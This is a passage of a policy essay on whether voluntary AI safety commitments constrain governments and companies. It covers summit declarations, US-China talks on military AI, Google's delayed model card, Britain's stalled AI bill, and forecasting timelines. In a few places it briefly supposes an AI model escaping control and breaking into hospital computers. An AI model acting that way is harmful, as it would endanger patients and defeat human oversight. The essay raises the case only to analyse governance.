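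Companies made their own promises in Seoul, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. Each company agreed to publish a policy by the Paris summit explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them, including, in the extreme case, not developing or deploying a model at all. The evaluation group METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025. One was a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI, which promised to finish it within three months but took six.

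Companies can also change their published policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it had adequate safeguards ready, arguing that stopping would achieve little while competitors went ahead.

Some legislators turned parts of these voluntary promises into law. Seven months after hosting the Seoul summit, South Korea passed an AI law that imposes safety duties on developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the Seoul signatory was the United States, not California, and in December 2025 Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU's rules for the most powerful models began to apply in August 2025, but they are part of a law that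 the European Commission proposed in 2021, so the law cannot have originated at Bletchley or Seoul.

### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the summit series the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and public services. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement in February 2025. It called for safe and trustworthy AI but contained no new commitment on severe risks. The most tangible result was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects that started with $400 million in pledges.

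The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, apparently for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and said too little about national security. Judging governments by their signatures would therefore have put Britain among the least committed, although it had the best-funded safety institute in the world.

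India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain signed the declaration, along with China and others, for a total of eighty-eight countries and international organisations. The declaration covered seven themes, including skills, energy and access to computing power, and was entirely voluntary. Separately, AI companies promised to share statistics on how people use their products and to improve testing in more languages. These promises could be useful, especially to countries whose languages the developers have neglected, but they have little to do with catastrophic harm. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but he could still endorse the declaration because it committed the United States to so little.

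Between Bletchley and New Delhi the number of signatories tripled, while the promises on severe risk became weaker. The governments had switched to easier commitments, like the school orchestra that switches to easier music in the comparison by Downs and his colleagues. Another, less cynical explanation is that many of the countries that joined later have no company capable of building the most advanced models, so they had good reason to care more about access to AI than about thresholds for other countries' research.

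### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was clear but probably easy to make, because the United States had already published a policy of keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and China has no obvious reason to hand control of its arsenal to a machine.

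The Lima sentence also covers only the final decision. If software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, recommended an immediate launch and left the president four minutes to respond, a human would still be in control in the sense that the two leaders affirmed. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to see how much it relies on software.

A month after the two presidents met in Lima, Congress wrote into a defence law that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Its members had been working on this wording before the meeting, so the law shows that the United States agreed with what it had promised, but not that the promise changed anything. American and Chinese officials held one round of formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round took place before Biden left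 office in January 2025.

Trump revived the subject in 2026. After he visited Beijing in May, China specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed newly announced channels for dialogue and the uncertainty about what they would achieve. During a state visit to Washington in September, Xi urged at the White House that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

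Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the visit ended with the two governments promising to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. For example, nobody outside the talks could say whether China had promised to notify the United States if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that then broke into an American hospital's computers.

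The White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. This difference hardly matters in itself, but the agreement was very short and the two accounts of it still did not match. They also differed slightly on when the next exchange would happen, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and China "in November".

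The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the US and Chinese leaders were about to meet again. The two governments would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. They had agreed on that channel in September, and almost seven weeks later it was still only planned.

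Even a working channel is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That would favour the dialogue over the channel, since officials who meet every few months are more likely to answer a call.

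Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same disagreement as in September. In a television interview the next day, Bessent announced a new agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

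These promises differ. If a few drones choose and attack a radar station on their own during a border skirmish, the attack breaks the first promise but probably not the other two. If a general approves an air campaign and the bombing is then fully automated for a month, with software picking the targets, the campaign may still satisfy the third, because a human was involved in launching it.

Exactly what China agreed to is also unclear. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's account of the meeting did include a general line about keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. A critic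 trying to hold either country to the agreement would have to quote an American official's television interview, which Chinese officials could say was inaccurate.

The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint written sentence, like the one from Lima, would be a modest improvement.

### The pledge that legislators quoted to Google

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Google promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them. It also promised to be open with the public about how it was carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

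On 25 March 2025 Google released a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google labelled the release "experimental". Journalists noticed the missing card in early April and brought up the Seoul pledge. Google published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer. In August, *Time* magazine reported on an open letter, also organised by PauseAI, in which sixty members of the British Parliament from several parties accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge and setting a dangerous precedent. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went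 through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

The pledge was too loosely worded to settle the argument. Google had not agreed to publish anything by the day of release, and nobody had defined when an "experimental" model counts as deployed, even one that millions of people can use. The campaigners seem to have understood this, because they also asked Google for a clearer promise to treat any publicly available model as deployed, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and say which outside organisations had tested each model and when.

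Google did not concede that it had broken its promise, but it came close to doing what the legislators had asked when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It published a model card and a separate report on severe risks at about the same time as the release, and named the British institute among the organisations with early access.

The letter may have helped, but new legal duties are a strong rival explanation for Google's improved paperwork. The EU's duties for developers of powerful models had begun to apply that August, and Google had signed the code of practice that tells companies how to meet them. California's law was due to take effect in January. A company facing both would have had to improve its paperwork even without complaints from London. The press coverage in April is somewhat more likely to have made a difference, since the first model card came out within weeks and before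 any of these duties applied, though Google may have been about to publish it anyway.

### Britain's missing bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservative government, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, had accepted that binding rules would eventually be needed but thought it too early to write them. Labour won, but in that month's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

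In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year to turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties. By February 2025 newspapers were reporting that the government had delayed the bill, partly to avoid a clash with the new American administration. In June they reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and be delayed by at least another year.

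Parliamentarians kept bringing up the promise. Chris Holmes, a Conservative in the House of Lords, reintroduced his AI bill in March 2025, though it had little chance of becoming law without the government's support. In December 2025 more than a hundred parliamentarians supported a campaign by the organisation ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The government replied that existing laws and regulators covered AI. This was a retreat from the manifesto, which had treated those laws as insufficient. Ministers never formally withdrew the promise, but by early 2026 they had not published a bill.

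The pressure kept ministers answering questions and made it awkward for them to deny that they had planned to legislate, but it had not produced the law. Because Labour had set no deadline and a British parliament can last five years, ministers could answer critics until 2029 by claiming that they still intended to keep their promise.

The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake images of real people. Parliament passed that ban in June 2025, and the government brought it into force in early 2026, soon after a scandal over such images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Deepfakes had identifiable victims and almost no defenders, whereas rules for the most powerful models would have affected a few companies whose investment the government wanted, and might have annoyed the United States.

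### Three years without a comparison group

The latest talks between the United States and China came a little over three years after the Bletchley summit. Even the fifteen years that Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for human rights treaties may have been too short to capture slower effects. Since Bletchley, Britain and the United States have both changed governments, and AI models have changed even more. So the record can show that critics quote promises and that some companies and ministers respond, but it is too short to show whether the responses last.

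The record also lacks a comparison group of otherwise similar governments that made no promises. Nearly every country with a leading AI developer signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, but it said so little about severe risks that we cannot tell from their later conduct what signing it would have changed. China signed at Bletchley and Paris but did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul, and it has tightened its own AI rules throughout, for reasons that include political censorship.

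The companies' safety policies give a slightly better estimate, because the Seoul summit set a deadline and anyone can count the documents. Of the twelve policies that METR found, three came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all published one before the summit opened. The other nine came from the seventeen signatories that did not already have a policy, or 53 per cent of them. Knowing how many of the nine would have written one anyway would require a comparison with similar companies that nobody had asked to sign.

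## Whether small AI safety promises could bind governments

The AI record is too short to show whether promises bind governments, but the human rights cases suggest several conditions that would have to hold. Outsiders must be able to see when a government breaks its promise. People at home must be willing and able to use the promise to put pressure on the government, and foreigners must have some leverage over it. The government must underestimate the consequences of making the promise, have no rival framing of the issue that would defeat its critics, and be able to make AI companies comply. All of this must happen while the promise still matters.

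Little research addresses these premises directly. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of the field, suggested that once AI institutions had become established, scholars could study how they socialise governments. Researchers have done more work on autonomous weapons and company pledges. Most conclusions about AI safety promises in general are therefore untested inferences from related subjects.

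### Two promises compared

Suppose a government signs a statement that humans should always remain in control of AI. It also accepts a duty to ensure that companies in its territory publish a new model's safety test results before releasing it. One of these companies releases a model on 3 March but doesn't publish the results until 20 March.

| Who might object | Using the statement on human control | Using the duty to publish |
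|---|---|---|
| A journalist | Has to argue about what control means | Compares two dates |
| An opposition legislator | Asks the minister for a definition | Names the model and asks why it was on sale |
| A rival company | Gains little | Complains that it waited for its own results |
| A judge | Has no rule to apply | Can order publication, if the duty is in law |
| A foreign government | Cannot see how the model is used | Reads the results, or notices that there are none |

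The government can escape the statement on control by pointing to any human who approved anything. The duty to publish is harder to escape, but the government could still call the March sale a trial, much as Google called its release "experimental". It could also accept an easy test, let the company test one version and sell another, or withhold results on grounds of national security.

A bigger gap is that the duty applies only when a company releases a model. A company can use a model for its own research for months without selling it, and some of the most worrying forecasts concern that use. The government could extend the duty to models used inside companies, but then critics would have no public release date to check against.

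The statement on human control may still have some value, since the European Community's eastern enlargement also began with a vague declaration. But the applicants knew they wanted to ask for membership next. Campaigners who want to build on the statement would first have to agree on what to ask for.

Whether companies keep their pledges depends heavily on the type of promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments made by fifteen companies in 2023 and by Apple in 2024. They turned the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

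The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might guard its weights well while sensibly keeping its methods secret. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish such information. If a company promises to publish something and doesn't, outsiders can detect the violation without seeing inside the company.

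The July 2023 pledge also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so it would not have applied to the release of the second most capable model in the world. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

### Whether companies will do what governments promise

Ending torture means changing how thousands of police officers behave, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they need very large data centres to do it. A capable government could put an inspector in each of these data centres. On this premise, promises about AI safety look more likely to bind governments than promises about human rights.

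However, governments want investment, military technology and other benefits from these companies, so officials may be reluctant to press them. A state also cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, or one that a foreign government has stolen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China could probably steal the training recipe for a very advanced American model, and perhaps the weights too.

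Two chapters of the 2013 volume examine what happens after companies make human rights pledges. Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf argue that companies can go through phases similar to those of governments, and that some former violators end up promoting the norm to others. Shell's history partly follows this pattern. In 1995 Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists from a region where people had protested against Shell's pollution. Campaigners abroad blamed the company. Shell added support for human rights to its business principles in 1997, and in 2000 it helped launch a code on how oil and mining companies should use security forces.

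A company that has spent money on better conduct has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same. Governments mostly lack this motive, because a government that stops torturing people loses nothing to a neighbour that continues. An AI developer that delays a release by a month to finish its tests may lose customers to one that doesn't wait, so it might well support a law requiring both to finish testing, though it might instead drop its tests.

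In the other chapter, Wagaki Mwangi, Lothar Rieth and Hans Peter Schmitz studied the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They thought local networks of member companies could improve compliance by letting companies learn from each other how to carry out the principles. The Compact's firmest requirement is a regular progress report. By early 2011 it had expelled more than 2,000 companies for failing to file one, but it did not verify the reports of those that stayed. A duty to publish AI test results would probably also be better at catching companies that publish nothing than companies that publish false results.

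Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Perhaps membership helped them comply, as Mwangi and her co-authors would hope. But these companies also had the most money and the largest safety teams, and they may have joined the forum because they were already doing much of the work.

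Promises can also weaken through repetition. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA's staff came to accept faulty seals before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI. A company relaxes a standard, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the relaxed standard becomes normal. The paper suggests that states competing over AI face similar pressure, and raises the question of whether their safety commitments erode differently from those of companies.

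Erosion is close to the reverse of entrapment, because each violation that nobody objects to makes the next one easier. The AI safety policies that companies have loosened since 2024 look more like erosion, although Google's improved publications look a little like entrapment.

### Who at home would use the promise

The families of the forty strikers knew who was in prison and had a strong reason to keep asking about them. Nobody yet knows who would die in an AI disaster, so the people with the most at stake cannot organise.

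Some invented numbers illustrate how large this problem could be. Suppose that a duty to publish test results would reduce everyone's yearly risk of dying in an AI accident by one in 100,000, in a country of fifty million people. The duty would save 500 lives a year on average, which is worth $5 billion if preventing a death is worth $10 million. Each citizen's share is only $100, and one more signature on a petition hardly changes the outcome, so most people will reasonably spend their time on something else, while a company that expects to lose $200 million by waiting for test results will hire lobbyists to oppose the duty.

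Campaign groups partly solve this problem by paying a few people to work on the issue full-time. Former employees of AI companies can help these groups because they know what happened inside. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* points to the public accounts of people who left leading developers between 2024 and 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. These former employees are probably AI's nearest equivalent to released prisoners, although they were free to leave and often had other well-paid job options.

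Simmons thinks treaties help most in transitional countries, which describes neither China, a stable autocracy, nor the United States, which despite its recent troubles is much nearer to a stable democracy. An AI safety promise could still give Americans something new to demand, because her reasoning about democracies applies to rights that citizens already enjoy, and Americans have no long-established right to see how a company tested a dangerous model. In China, domestic critics would face the same obstacles with AI as with human rights, and the government would have to want the norm for its own reasons.

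### When the harm crosses a border

Xinyuan Dai's chapter in the 2013 volume distinguishes agreements by whether a government that breaks them hurts mainly its own citizens, as with torture, or other countries, as with trade. Promises about AI include both kinds.

| Broken promise | Who is harmed | Who has a direct reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use AI to track peaceful protesters | The state's own citizens | Domestic opposition |
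| To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon | Potentially people everywhere | Domestic groups and most governments |
| To warn other states about a model that has escaped control | People wherever it spreads | The governments that got no warning |
| To keep humans in charge of military attacks | Foreigners first, and both sides if a war starts by mistake | Rivals and their allies |

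Governments can act quickly when harm crosses a border, and this is the best reason to expect AI promises to do better than the ban on torture. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. By the end of September, five months later, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to notify each other of such accidents, and the Soviet Union had signed it. Drafting the Convention against Torture took seven years.

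But the notification convention lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Negotiators agreed quickly partly because they left out the subject that governments most wanted to keep secret. An AI agreement might similarly cover civilian accidents and exempt military ones, even if the same model were involved in both.

Chernobyl also left a radioactive cloud that scientists could trace to its source. If a copied model broke into hospital computers in several countries, investigators might spend weeks working out who had trained it and who was running it, and the developer's government could deny responsibility in the meantime. The agreement on notification came after the accident, so Chernobyl does not show that governments will enforce a promise before anyone has been hurt.

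Governments would also need a suitable way to punish each other. If a country responds to a rival's careless AI development by dropping its own safety tests, it makes everyone less safe, including its own people. It could instead refuse to share technology or close its market to the rival's models. European Union law already allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones. The United States and China are harder to hurt, and each has to expect the other to retaliate.

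Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a mathematical model to study a similar problem, a race to dominate a market through AI. Sanctioning every risk-taker could make society worse off. Voluntary commitments backed by sanctions, from either peers or an institution, benefited society in all the short-race scenarios they considered. This supports the idea that governments can start with voluntary promises, but it gives little reason for confidence in the summit declarations, which have no sanctions.

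### Rivalry as a counter-frame

A government accused of breaking an AI promise can say that it had to keep up with a rival. The argument is persuasive because the rival exists and its laboratories are secret. To rebut it, critics have to show that the rival is being careful, which they usually can't.

Autonomous weapons are the closest test so far. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, point out that after ten years of work by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a network of organisations seeking a ban, there was still no treaty against the weapons. They fault the campaign for "over-securitization", which roughly means presenting the weapons too heavily as a security threat. AI safety campaigners could make the same mistake, because a defence minister who is convinced that AI could overwhelm any army may conclude that his country needs it first.

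Sympathy can also weaken criticism. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they support its defence against Russia. This tolerance, like Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention, suggests that governments judge a weapon partly by who uses it and why.

Tolerance of this kind may change the norm itself. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticise standard theories of norms for focusing too much on deliberation and too little on practice. In their view, how armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons can set standards of what is appropriate. If diplomats spend years agreeing on a statement about human control, soldiers could meanwhile get used to approving whatever a machine recommends, and that approval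 might become what everyone means by control.

The security argument has a weakness for AI that it doesn't have for torture. Officials who order torture usually believe it will make their country safer. A leader who thinks a model might escape human control has no reason to want it, whatever the rival is doing, because it would threaten his own country too. So rivalry is a much better excuse for building risky AI if the danger seems remote, or if each government believes its own companies are the careful ones.

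Accidents may reduce the secrecy. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that after air defence systems hit their own side, more people spoke up and more reports appeared on how the systems worked. In 2003, for example, an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British jet and killed both crew members. An accident like that is hard to hide from an ally. A government could more easily hide a failed safety test inside a company that killed nobody.

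### Whether governments know what they are signing

Governments can easily underestimate what a promise about AI will cost, since even specialists misjudge the technology's progress. In August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast how much AI would speed up AI research. Even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4 per cent chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 times by November. They now estimate that it has. A minister who signs a promise about "the most capable models" can hardly know what those models will be able to do in two years, or how much money she will be asking companies to give up.

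Governments have largely avoided making AI safety promises that demand much of them. The newspaper Dawn reported that critics found the New Delhi declaration too generic to protect the public. Officials who don't know what a promise will require of them can protect themselves by wording it vaguely.

Campaigners therefore face a trade-off. A vague promise is easy to obtain but hard to hold a government to, while a specific one will be studied by the government's lawyers. A promise that looks minor and technical might get past them. A duty to publish test results is a decent candidate, because it sounds like paperwork and does not directly forbid anything. But once the results are public, officials may find it awkward to allow the sale of a model that failed.

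### Promises that take the place of laws

A promise may also help a government avoid stronger rules, as Hathaway suspected ratifying a human rights treaty could. Wang and colleagues warn that a company's pledge can give the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A legislator who thinks companies are already testing their models has less reason to push for those regulations quickly.

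Whether this makes promises harmful depends on how well companies keep them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies would do 20 per cent of the desired safety work without any promise, and 90 per cent under a binding law. With no voluntary promise, the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, so the expected amount of safety work is

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 per cent.

Now suppose that a voluntary promise lowers the law's chance of passing to 10 per cent. If companies do half of the desired work under the promise, the expected amount is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54 per cent, and the promise has helped. If they do only 30 per cent of it, the expected amount is 36 per cent, and everyone would have been safer without the promise. The promise makes no difference when companies do about 36 per cent of the work under it.

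That threshold can't be compared directly with the 53 per cent that Wang and colleagues found, because their score measures what companies documented, and some companies would have done that work anyway. A promise might also raise the chance of a law, for example by giving legislators a ready-made text, as seems to have happened in California. A time limit would reduce the danger. If the White House commitments had expired after two years, the companies and the government would have had to explain in 2025 what would replace them.

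### How much time there is

Entrapment has usually been slow. The next table shows when several past changes would finish if a similar process started in January 2027.

| Change | Time taken | Would finish in |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the notification convention, 1986 | 5 months | June 2027 |
| Britain's move from resisting a cluster munitions ban to giving up the weapons, 2006–08 | 18 months | Mid-2028 |
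| Ban on blinding laser weapons, from the first diplomatic push to the treaty, 1986–95 | 9 years | 2036 |
| Israel's Landau report to the High Court ruling against its methods, 1987–99 | 12 years | 2039 |
| Morocco's human rights council to its truth commission, 1990–2004 | 14 years | 2041 |

These examples are fairly favourable because each process ended in some kind of success. The campaign against autonomous weapons would have no entry in the last column.

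Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a process as quick as Britain's would probably finish too late to influence how companies build the first automated researchers, and only something like the response to Chernobyl would be fast enough.

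The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave far later dates. It considered AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039 and an even chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. A twelve-year process starting in 2027 would therefore have about a four in five chance of finishing before such AI arrived.

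The forecasts are hard to compare directly because AI could automate research inside one company years before it could do every office job at a reasonable price. The institute's survey also closed on 11 May 2026, six months before the estimate that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. The newer evidence favours the earlier dates, although Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors.

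*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars see two important differences between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is developing faster than institutions can respond, and there is no agreement on its danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Even after Hiroshima, governments took twelve years to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Rapid progress could also help, because new abilities and accidents would give critics more evidence and might shock governments into acting within months. But rapid progress makes promises go out of date. A duty written in 2027 to test models before release could miss the most dangerous systems by 2029 if companies mainly used those systems themselves instead of releasing them.

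The AI Futures Project also assumes in its dates that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Lifland and his colleagues want one. If governments promised to slow development and companies obeyed, other promises would have more time to take hold. But to get that promise in 2027, campaigners would need governments to accept the most demanding commitment first, whereas in the spiral model governments start with ones that demand little.
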